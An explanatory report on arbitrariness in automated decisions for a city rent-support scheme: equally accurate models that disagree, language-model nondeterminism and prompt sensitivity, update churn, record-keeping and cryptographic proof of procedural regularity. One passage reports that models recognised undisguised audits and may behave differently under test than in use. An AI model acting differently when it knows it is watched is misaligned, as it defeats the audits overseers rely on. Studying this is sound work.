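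The researchers' case study is RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They built simple scoring systems with whole-number points from records of 17,542 releases, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Among the near-best models, they found 78 with similar error rates across age, sex and nationality. Two of these drawn at random gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time. The lowest possible figure would have been 54% for 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error rate in this study. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people. The points varied a lot from model to model, but the models tended to be wrong about the same people, and they disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off.

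So multiplicity can be much milder than the theory allows, although the contrast with the COMPAS figures is smaller than it looks. If the models all give the same prediction for 70% of people, at least one model differs on each of the other 30%, so ambiguity is roughly 30%. That is well within the range Marx and colleagues found, and a more exhaustive search could only raise it. Singh and Castillo also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a risk score, and they suspect that conditions like this reduced multiplicity by excluding some models that would have given different predictions. The city could impose similar conditions, such as that a higher rent never makes approval less likely.

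In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best network for the same dataset and design, and the network whose settings the researchers had tuned did not stand out.

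At least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others on 1.2% to 50% of images, depending on the dataset and design. The lowest share was for blood cell images, with about 12,000 training images and 99% accuracy, and the highest was for breast ultrasound, with 546 training images and accuracy below 90%. Because the share varies so much, a deployer can't rely on another study's figure and has to measure its own.

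### Voting and abstaining

The most obvious remedy is to keep all ten models and let the majority decide. This combination is called an ensemble, and its answers usually depend less on luck than a single model's. But voting does little for a tenant on whom the models split 5–5 or 6–4, since another ten models could easily give a different result. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain when the agreement rate is too low.

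On the income data, a single model misclassified 17% of people. The ensemble misclassified 8% of the people it decided, while the error rate among those it set aside was close to 40%. Abstaining therefore removed many cases that the models often got wrong. The drawback is the number of cases left undecided, which would have been almost half on the COMPAS data. Cooper and colleagues also tried making each voter an ensemble. This left fewer cases undecided, but it raised the error rate among decided cases on the income data from 8% to 14%.

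A stricter deployer could withhold the recommendation in every case where any competing model gives a different prediction. The abstention rate then equals the ambiguity, according to *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022). With an ambiguity of 44%, the city's caseworkers would have to decide 4,400 applications a year without a recommendation.

Lockfisch and colleagues required unanimity in ensembles of two, five and ten networks. In most settings, two such ensembles contradicted each other less often than two single networks did, though breast ultrasound was an exception for two of the four designs. Abstaining when networks disagree can't catch errors they all make. In the chest X-ray results, every network misclassified some images in the same way, so the ensembles were unanimous and wrong. In the rent-support scheme, if every network wrongly rejected a tenant,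 the unanimous vote would not prompt a caseworker to review the refusal.

Voting also makes decisions harder to explain, because the reasons have to come from ten models instead of one. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, add that an ensemble's result is harder to challenge because it hides the disagreement among the models. The city can reduce this problem by recording the vote split in each case file. If the system abstains and nobody picks up the case, the outcome amounts to a refusal.

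### Training models to agree

Developers can also try to make independently trained models agree in the first place. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' scores. Their proofs start from an identity:

D = 2·(E₁ + E₂ − 2·E_avg)

E₁ and E₂ are the mean squared errors of the two models, and E_avg is the error of a model that averages their scores. If the two models disagree a lot, some of their errors cancel, and the average is clearly more accurate than either model. So if averaging would barely improve accuracy, the models must agree.

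Averaging two neural networks of size n gives a network of size 2n, and the best network of size 2n is at least as accurate as that average. If training finds a near-best model at each size, two networks of size n therefore disagree by at most about four times the drop in error from size n to size 2n. Estimating this bound doesn't require building the average. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for decision trees that predict a number, and for two popular ways of combining many small models.

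The city could ask its developer to double the model's size and measure the error on records not used in training. If the error falls only from 0.160 to 0.158, D is at most about 0.008, and the typical gap between two models' scores is at most about 0.09. That is good agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, but a gap of that size can still change the result for a tenant near the cut-off. Larger models also cost more to train and are harder to explain. Researchers have studied a stricter goal, that two training runs usually produce the identical model, but this requires special algorithms that often need far more data and computing.

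Calibration is a less demanding adjustment. It corrects a model's scores so that, for example, about 70% of the people who get a score of 0.7 turn out to have the predicted outcome. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (Cavus, 2026) tested it on nine credit datasets. It reduced disagreement between models where the original scores were poorly calibrated. On two small datasets whose models were already well calibrated, it made both disagreement and calibration worse, probably because the adjustment was based on fewer than 300 cases. A developer should therefore compare disagreement before and after calibrating.

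### The benefit of the doubt, or a lottery

Some cases will stay close whatever the developer does. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with typical single models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Total accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, partly because most people in the test group did not reoffend, so predicting low risk was usually right.

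The equivalent for rent support would be to approve any tenant whom at least one model would approve. This is harder to justify when money is short. Giving one prisoner a lower score takes nothing from other prisoners, though it may put the public at more risk. But if the city's budget covers 5,000 tenants, each doubtful approval uses money that could have gone to a tenant with a clearer case.

The city could approve the 4,600 clear cases and fill the remaining 400 places by lottery from the 1,000 borderline cases, giving each borderline tenant a 40% chance. It could instead pick one of the ten models at random for each tenant, so a tenant approved by seven of the ten would have a 70% chance. Either way, the city should draw only once for each tenant. The main drawback is that a tenant who loses gets no reason except the draw. A lottery also leaves useful information uncollected if a phone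 call to her landlord would have settled the matter.

### Is arbitrariness unfair in itself?

Many researchers assume that a decision is unfair if it depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Meyer and colleagues report one argument based on American credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. A lender will struggle to justify a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

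In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue instead that arbitrariness is not a moral concern except in special circumstances. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on the complaint that a lender's method serves the lender's aims badly. A lender owes it to applicants not to refuse them because of their race, for example, but it is odd to think that it also owes them an efficient pursuit of its own profit. Creel and Hellman justify the duty to give reasons differently, as a way to expose forbidden criteria, correct factual errors and show people what they could improve.

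Creel and Hellman consider it the more serious wrong when one arbitrary model shuts a person out everywhere. Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants apply to five employers, each of which rejects 30% of them. All five employers will reject about two of the applicants if their mistakes are independent, but 300 if they use the same model. Creel and Hellman note that different algorithms can have the same effect if they are based on the same data.

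This creates a problem for the remedies above, because training methods that bring models into agreement could make the five employers' tools agree with one another, even if they come from five developers. Each employer's decisions would then depend less on luck, but an applicant whom one tool wrongly rejected would be more likely to be rejected by the others.

Creel and Hellman's position allows less arbitrariness in the rent-support scheme than it seems to. They discuss fields such as hiring and lending, where no outside rule sets the criteria, and they accept that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. A public scheme has criteria, and tenants who meet them have a claim to support. The city also runs the only scheme, so a single refusal is enough to shut a tenant out. Lockfisch and colleagues similarly suggest that patients are arguably entitled to consistent, evidence-based treatment.

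To learn what lay people think of multiplicity, Meyer and colleagues explained it to online workers, checked that they understood it, and described a model for one of eight tasks. Participants rated the model's fairness before and after learning how multiplicity affected it. Their overall ratings did not change significantly. They became more likely to think that the outcomes might be unfair, but not more likely to think that using the model was inappropriate. The scholarly literature would suggest roughly the reverse, since it treats multiplicity mainly as a problem of procedure.

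Participants had much firmer views on what to do when two models disagree. They chose among six responses: keep the original model's answer, train a more complex model, ask a human expert, decide at random, or default to the good or the bad outcome. They liked asking a human expert most and deciding at random least. They also strongly opposed keeping the original model's answer, which is what developers normally do. Their preferences varied with the stakes and whether the task involved a reward or a punishment, so the city can't assume that its tenants would rank the options the same way.

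People's dislike of random choice is a real drawback of lotteries, even though they often accept lotteries for dividing scarce goods. But those who prefer an expert may think too highly of experts. When the models split 7–3 on a case, two drawn at random agree 53% of the time, and the Texas magistrates agreed hardly more often about similar cases. A caseworker can improve on the models if she finds information they lacked, for example by asking the tenant for a missing payslip. If she only rereads the same figures, the result may depend on which caseworker picks up the file.

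## Getting repeatable judgments from language models

A predictive model normally gives a file the same score every time a caseworker runs it, but a language model may not. The city might still want a language model because it can read things that a predictive model can't, such as a landlord's letter or a tenant's account of why she lost her shifts. The city can also give it the written policy instead of thousands of past cases. Even with the policy, the model could recommend approving a file on Monday and refusing the same file on Tuesday.

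Chance and computer arithmetic can make a model's judgments unrepeatable, even when the input is identical. Judgments can also lack invariance, changing with the wording of a letter or the order of tenants in a list. Fixing one problem does little to fix the other, since even a fully deterministic model can judge a reworded application differently.

### Chance in the output

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. If "approve" has a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. Many models write out some reasoning before the verdict. This involves hundreds of draws, and an early one can change everything that follows.

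A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 1 it picks tokens according to the model's unadjusted probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, the temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeat scores, depending on the model.

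Setting the temperature to 0 is the easiest way to make a model's judgments more repeatable, but some providers don't allow it. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared several models as graders in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), they had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1.

### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

A language model's output often varies even at temperature 0, which should make it deterministic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

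In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation to changes in the number of requests that a server handles together. To save time, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same moment into a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. A tenant's result can therefore depend on how busy the service was, because the number of other requests affects the rounding, even though their content isn't mixed into hers. A common explanation is that graphics chips do many additions in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, but the company's engineers point out that a chip repeating the same calculation on the same numbers gives exactly the same result.

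Rounding rarely matters, because one token usually scores well above the others. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, though, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice can affect every later token. The engineers gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

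Most of those 80 answers may have differed only in phrasing, so the test doesn't measure how often a verdict changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this for models used as graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better of two answers to each of 50 questions, ten times at temperature 0. Its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the questions, and two randomly chosen runs disagreed on 6.4%. On a larger set, runs disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least 5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both ran on the same cloud platform. A deployer therefore can't assume that one model's rate applies to another, even one by the same developer. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but considers batching one likely source.

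In the full study, Gemini also ranked ten models, and the same ones came top in all ten runs because the changes in individual verdicts largely cancelled out. This is reassuring for someone who only wants a ranking, but much less so for the rent-support scheme, because the city could get the same approval rate every time it ran a month's files while approving different tenants.

### Wording and layout

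The wording of the city's instructions or the tenants' documents can affect the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers under two instructions that meant the same thing. The majority verdict changed with the wording in a quarter of a small set of cases. The city's choice of instructions is much like its choice among equally accurate predictive models. The same instructions apply to every tenant, but the result for a tenant close to the line may depend on a phrase that nobody considered.

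Differences in the tenants' own documents are more troubling, because they lead the tool to treat similar people differently. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 job candidates across 17 occupations, each with fixed skills, experience and achievements. They produced five versions of each candidate's resume: one in plain bullet points, one padded, one in paragraphs, one in the polished style of AI writing, and one with the kind of errors that document conversion introduces. An automatic check removed 5 of the 510 resumes because they had changed the facts. Each model then scored each resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job.

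Changing the presentation changed the result of these comparisons in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes were small, since a move from a tie to a one-point lead counts. Even the best model, which put the stronger candidate ahead 78% of the time, had 29.6% of its comparisons change. All the models tested were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, so the leading models may well do better. For one of the tested models, conversion errors had the largest effect, changing 47% of comparisons, while padding changed 25%. The rent-support tool could have the same weakness, which would hurt tenants who photograph their documents because they don't own a scanner.

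The way a document states a probability can also change a model's advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions and worded the same odds in two ways, such as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. At temperature 0, seven models changed their advice between wordings in 32.4% of cases. Direct reversals between yes and no made up only 0.6% of cases, and nearly all the other changes were between a definite answer and "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one. When three of the models answered identical prompts repeatedly, their advice changed much less often, so the wording was responsible for most of the effect.

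### The order of candidates

If the city can't afford to support everyone who qualifies, it might ask the model which of two tenants needs help more. One tenant then has to come first in the prompt.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested order along with several other features of screening. The researchers built 15 resumes for each of 14 job descriptions from India, 210 in all. For each job, one resume had exactly the required qualifications, seven lacked one to three of them, and seven added one to three preferred qualifications. Subject experts agreed with the intended order of the resumes in about 80% of their judgments. The researchers then ran four open models at temperature 0, with 20 calls per resume, and asked for judgments in six forms: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a comparison of two resumes, and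 a ranking of four.

All four models picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time. In a list of four resumes, the models picked the strongest one most often when it came last.

Other studies found the opposite preference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favoured whoever came first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In Yagubyan's tests, one of the two models favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks. Because the direction of the preference depends on the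 model and the task, the city can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. A model may put tenant A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied this with data on homeless households and emergency patients. They use a coefficient from classical statistics:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of such loops among all groups of three, and T_max is the largest number possible. Five tenants form ten groups of three, and at most five of these can be loops. If the model produces three loops, ζ is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would score close to 0 with many tenants.

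A high ζ doesn't guarantee that a ranking is repeatable. A program that put the tenants in random order and answered every comparison according to that order would score a perfect 1, but its next run would produce a different ranking. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measure how similar the rankings from separate runs are. Of their three models, Llama had the fewest loops, while Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. The researchers connect loops to procedural justice because loops make a household's place in the queue depend on how the software happens to resolve the contradictions.

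### The form of the answer

A model's judgment also depends on whether the city asks for a score or a shortlisting decision. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a resume, the average score out of 100 fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs with every model. The share of runs that shortlisted the resume fell for 12 jobs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but for only two with Nemotron-3-Ultra. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 after the removals, yet it shortlisted both versions in every run, so its decisions were perfectly repeatable even though they ignored the three missing qualifications.

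Scores preserve more information, but someone has to choose the cut-off. The cut-offs that the researchers found best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions were 53, 56, 73 and 73. A city that switched models but kept a cut-off of 60 could therefore change many decisions without changing its policy. For two of the models, even the best cut-off matched the shortlisting decisions only about 80% of the time, so asking for a score is partly a different procedure from asking for a decision.

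Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared two ways of using a language model to screen job applications. In the first, the model read a resume and a job description together and scored the fit in a single call. In the second, one copy of the model represented the employer and saw only the job description, another represented the candidate and saw only the resume, and the two exchanged messages before a fixed rule decided who advanced. Across 600 constructed pairs of resumes and jobs, with GPT-5.5, 33.3% of applications advanced under the single call and 39.3% under the exchange.

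They then took 191 borderline applications, ran each procedure three times, and adjusted the single call's cut-off so that both procedures passed the same number overall. The single call passed 43 applications in all three runs and the exchange passed 36, but only 24 were on both lists. In three further runs of the exchange, all 24 of these passed every time, compared with seven of the 12 that only the exchange had consistently passed. The exchange typically took eight calls per application instead of one. The two procedures differ in too many ways to tell which feature mattered, and the study has no evidence about which one picks better employees. It does show that a deployer who reports only the pass rate can switch procedures, and so change many of the people who pass, without anyone noticing.

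### Answers that are stable and wrong

In *Confidently Wrong* (March 2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". The city might have a similar rule, such as a savings limit that doesn't apply to pensioners unless they own a second home. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under one invented statute. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers wrongly rejected an eligible person. New instructions reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

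The researchers' company sells a rule engine that competes with language models for this work, so they had an interest in the result. Most of the seven errors had also disappeared by April, under the same model name, so the figures are little guide to what current models can do. The example still shows why a city can't rely on repeat runs alone, since those seven cases would have scored perfectly on a repeat test.

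Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, found the same pattern when models selected genes from a table of statistical results. In one task, each of three models returned the same list in all ten of its runs, but only one model's list matched the correct answer. Another overlapped with it slightly, and the third not at all. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, models gave essays similar scores on repeated runs, but each tended to score too harshly or too leniently. Averaging several runs of such a model reduces random variation but does not correct this bias.

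In an extreme case from Chen and Xiao's study, simple word-matching programs changed only 4% to 5% of their comparisons when the presentation changed, but they put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time. To detect errors that persist when the presentation changes, the city needs cases with known answers, such as the worked cases its policy staff prepared by hand.

### A repeat test for the rent-support scheme

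To measure repeatability, the city draws 500 of last year's files at random and runs each ten times with the same instructions, settings and model version. It spreads the runs over different days and hours, because a test on a quiet Sunday might miss the effect of a busy server. It also asks the developer to turn off caching, which returns a stored answer to a repeated request. Ayyagari did not rule out partial caching, so regards the measured rates of disagreement as minimums.

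Suppose ten runs give the following results. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so we calculate their agreement rate the same way as for ten predictive models.

| Split over ten runs | Files | Share of pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 450 | 0 of 45, or 0% |
| 9–1 | 30 | 9 of 45, or 20% |
| 6–4 | 20 | 24 of 45, or 53% |

The judgment changed at least once for 50 of the 500 files, or one in ten. The average disagreement between two runs is (30 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.533) / 500, or 3.3%.

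If the city ran a whole year's applications again, about 3.3% of the recommendations, or about 333 of 10,000, would change even though no tenant's circumstances had. This is only an estimate from a sample of 500 files, and the true number could easily be anywhere from 230 to 430.

The 10% is the share of files the model is unsure about, and so roughly the share that the city's caseworkers would have to examine if every unstable file went to them. Unlike the 3.3%, this figure tends to grow with the number of runs. A file with a 5% chance of refusal on each run will still get ten approvals in a row about 60% of the time, and another ten runs might reveal that it is unstable. A developer that reports this figure after three runs will therefore look better than one that reports it after ten.

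A third figure is the chance that a single run gives a file its less common answer. That happens in 10% of runs for files that split 9–1 and 40% for files that split 6–4, which comes to 2.2% of all runs, or 220 applications a year. Yagubyan uses "flip rate" for this third figure, while Ayyagari uses it for disagreement between pairs of runs. Yagubyan's average was 13.6%, at temperature 1 and with the order of the answers shuffled between runs, so it isn't comparable with Ayyagari's 6.4%.

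These averages can't show whether a particular tenant's refusal was bad luck, so the city has to rerun her file to find out. If ten runs all end in refusal, chance is an unlikely explanation, though the refusal may still be wrong. If six end in refusal and four in approval, she has a good reason to complain.

The city also needs these results before it can test invariance. Suppose it replaces the typed payslips in the 500 files with scanned copies, and 8% of the recommendations change. Since 3.3% would have changed anyway, the scans account for roughly five percentage points. Mixing the altered files in with ordinary work would help. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised an undisguised audit, so a model may behave differently in an obvious test than in use.

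### Comparing the remedies

Deterministic serving removes all variation in the arithmetic by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In Thinking Machines' speed test with a smaller model, it raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. A city with 10,000 applications a year can accept that slowdown, but the city or its developer has to control the server or find a provider that offers the option.

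Making the output repeatable can hide close cases. A file that used to split 6–4 across repeated runs will now get the same answer every time, and the city will no longer see that a stray comma might have changed it. The city should therefore first run each file several times, at a higher temperature or with harmless changes in wording, to find the unstable ones, and only then make the output repeatable.

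Fixed instructions ensure that every tenant's case is assessed with the same prompt, which is not guaranteed if caseworkers type their own questions. The city can try five or six wordings on the worked cases before it settles on one. It should also include the relevant facts in the prompt. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models that prioritised homeless households decided inconsistently when the prompt gave no explicit information about risk.

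Fixed instructions don't help when tenants' documents differ in style, but the city can standardise the documents too, for example by copying income, rent and arrears into a form before the model judges the case. When Zhang and colleagues converted every probability to one standard format, the share of cases in which the advice changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. However, the conversion can also introduce errors.

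Scoring each file alone against a rubric, a written list of criteria, removes the effects of order and can't produce loops, because scores always form a ranking. The scores can still change with how a file is presented, as Chen and Xiao found using this method. A rubric also works only if the model notices what is missing. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the models reliably spotted added qualifications but detected missing ones at rates from 26% to 87%.

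If the city does need comparisons, it can ask about each pair in both orders and average the results. If the model picks whichever tenant is listed second both times, the average is a tie, which correctly reflects that the model showed no consistent preference between them. But comparing every pair of 1,000 borderline tenants in both orders takes nearly a million calls, and doing the same for all 10,000 applicants would take about 100 million.

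Taking a majority vote across several runs reduces the effect of chance on the output. Yagubyan estimated that a majority vote needs an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs, and 15 for the most variable questions. The table below applies several rules to the rent-support scheme, assuming that each file's split in the repeat test shows the true probability of each outcome. Referral means that a caseworker decides without a recommendation.

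| Rule | Runs per application | Recommendations a year that differ from the file's usual answer | Referrals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 220 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 158 | 0 |
| Majority of eleven | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| Three runs, refer any split | 3 | 26 | 450 |
| Five runs, refer any split | 5 | 4 | 611 |

As with predictive models, voting helps little with close splits. Even with eleven votes, a file that splits 6–4 has a 25% chance of getting its less common answer. Referral works much better for the same number of runs, and 450 referrals a year, or about nine a week, seems a reasonable workload.

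Referring the city's unstable files to a second language model, or having several different models vote, helps less than one would expect because models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the questions where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

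To catch stable errors as well, the city should have caseworkers decide a random sample of the unanimous files, perhaps 200 a year, without first seeing the recommendation.

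## Controlling changes and proving which procedure was used

Checks on unanimous files will eventually find a mistake that the tool makes every time, and the city will want to correct it. Suppose the developer delivers a better version in June. The city may then have refused one tenant in May and approved another in July with the same rent, income and savings, and only the date would explain the difference. Keeping the old version would treat them alike, but it would wrongly refuse the July tenant too.

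### How many decisions an update changes

For an old version A and a new version B, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, define churn, the share of decisions that change, as

churn = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[A(xᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)]

Suppose a yes-or-no model errs on 15% of cases and its replacement errs on 13%. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The share of decisions that change therefore ranges from 2%, if the old model also made every mistake the new one makes, to 28% (15% + 13%), if the two have no mistakes in common. For the city, that is 200 to 2,800 of 10,000 recommendations.

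The two error rates alone can't narrow this range. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the upper limit and notes that two imperfect models can agree about everyone. If the mistakes were statistically independent, churn would be 0.15 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.85, or 24%. Models tend to be wrong about the same people, so the real figure is usually lower, but the city has to measure it.

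It can then also work out how many people lose from the improvement. Suppose churn is 10%, or 1,000 recommendations. If the new model makes 200 fewer mistakes overall, it must correct 600 old mistakes and introduce 400 new ones, all for tenants who would have received the right answer before the update.

Developers can reduce churn by penalising the new model during training for departing from the old one, though it will then keep some of the old model's mistakes. They can also predict where churn will occur. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which equally good models disagree often include most of the cases that change at the next update. If the city has kept ten models, it can watch the files on which they disagree.

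### Choosing when a new version applies

The city can freeze the system for an application round, so that the same version assesses everyone who applies between January and March. The freeze has to cover the model, the instructions, the cut-off and the software that reads documents. It becomes hard to defend if someone discovers a serious error in February, so the city should decide in advance who may lift it, and require them to rerun the whole round if they do.

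Before each update, the city should run both versions on its stored files and worked cases and compare the results file by file, because approval rates don't show how many individual results changed. When Gao and Jiang switched between their two screening procedures using Claude Opus 4.7, the number of applications that advanced rose only from 204 to 213 out of 600, but 39 individual results changed. Each procedure ran only once in this comparison, so some of the 39 changes may be due to chance.

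The city can use the 3.3% from its repeat test to allow for chance. If the old and new versions give different answers on 45 of the 500 stored files (9%), most of the difference probably comes from the update. Caseworkers can read those 45 files and check which answer the written policy supports.

Pending applications can go through the new version. Whether to reopen past ones should depend on why the city made the update. If the old version broke the written policy, for instance by counting a disability payment as income, the city should decide the affected cases again, as it would after any misreading of a rule. If the new version only predicts arrears a little better, reopening every case would mean that no decision was ever final. Taking support away from tenants whom the new version would refuse is even harder to justify, since they may have signed a lease relying on that support.

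If the city leaves past decisions alone, it should announce a changeover date and use the new version for tenants who apply on or after that date. If the version depended on when a caseworker reached a tenant's file, the length of the city's queue would determine which one she got. A published date does let well-informed tenants time their applications to get the version that suits them. For the first month, the city could run both versions and use whichever result is better for the tenant, which costs extra only when the results differ.

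### When the supplier changes the model

A freeze works only if the deployer controls the version. Many deployers send their cases to a language model on a supplier's servers, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model. Most of the errors that Simpson and colleagues found in March 2026 had disappeared by April, although the model's name was the same. That was an improvement, but a deployer that had tested the model in March was using a different system in April.

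Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of such services cannot verify which model ran, at what numerical precision, with what hidden instructions or with how much reasoning. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a supplier could also quietly serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than it advertises.

The city's contract can require dated versions, notice of changes, and a period in which the old and new models are both available. The city can also check for changes each night by rerunning 50 stored files that have each always received the same answer, with an alarm if four or more get a different one. If each file has at most a 1% chance of an unusual answer, a false alarm would happen only about once in 600 nights. This check would miss a small change that affects only close cases, so the city should still rerun the full 500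 files every month or so.

Once a supplier retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the decisions it made. The city should finish any appeal that depends on a rerun before the model is retired, and test the replacement model like any other update. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, avoids this problem because the city can keep a copy.

Version control can also fail inside a public body. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) notes that many American jurisdictions require certified voting software but have often run uncertified updates because of pressure to fix bugs or add functions.

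### Records for rerunning a decision

To rerun a decision months later, a reviewer needs the following:

| Item | What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The tenant's form and documents exactly as the model received them | Converting the original scans again produces different text |
| Model version | The supplier's dated name, or a copy of the model's files | Nobody can tell which version refused her |
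| Prompt | The full instructions, including any the tenant and caseworker never saw | The reviewer tests this year's wording on last year's case |
| Retrieved documents | The text of any guidance or records the software looked up, as it stood that day | Guidance that the city edited in June affects the rerun of a May decision |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, cut-off | The reviewer can't separate chance from a real difference |
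| Output | The whole answer, the score and any vote split | There is nothing to compare the rerun with |
| Override | The caseworker's final decision, reasons and name | The file contains a recommendation that nobody followed |

Kroll and colleagues explain that a system is reproducible only if it records everything it takes from its surroundings. They give the example of a program that bases a random choice on how long it has been running, which depends on what else the computer is doing. A hosted language model has a similar problem unless the supplier offers deterministic serving, so the reviewer may have to rerun the file several times.

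The easiest way to find gaps in these records is to have someone outside the team try to reproduce old decisions from the records alone. The city could do this every quarter with 50 old records. Because they contain payslips and perhaps medical letters, the city should restrict access to the records and delete them when the time for appeals and audits has passed.

### Procedural regularity

A tenant who distrusts the city won't be reassured by records that the city keeps and could edit. Publishing the rule doesn't fully answer her either, because she may doubt that the city applied it to her. Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, call the property she is looking for procedural regularity, which means that a decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies it consistently in each case. They want systems to guarantee that:

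- the decision-maker used the same rule for every decision;
- it fixed and recorded the full rule before it knew whom the rule would affect;
- anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision;
- no interested party controls any random input.

Full disclosure would help with some of this, but it isn't always possible. A tax office can't publish the signs of evasion it looks for, and the city can't publish its tenants' bank statements. Kroll and colleagues propose a method that can prove regularity while keeping the rule and the data secret.

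It starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the city combines the file containing its rule with a long random key and calculates

c = H(key, rule)

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the rule gives a completely different string. The city publishes c and keeps the rule and the random key secret. Nobody can work out the rule from c. If the hash didn't include the key, someone might find the rule by trying every cut-off from 30% to 50% and seeing which one gives c. If the city later gives the rule and the key to a court, the court can recalculate c. The city can't substitute another rule, because it isn't feasible to find a different rule and key that give the same c.

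The full method has four steps:

1. Before it takes applications, the city publishes A, a commitment to its rule.
2. For each tenant, it publishes B, a commitment to her file, and C, a commitment to the result.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the file in B gives the result in C.
4. If someone challenges the decision, a court or auditor can order the city to open the commitments.

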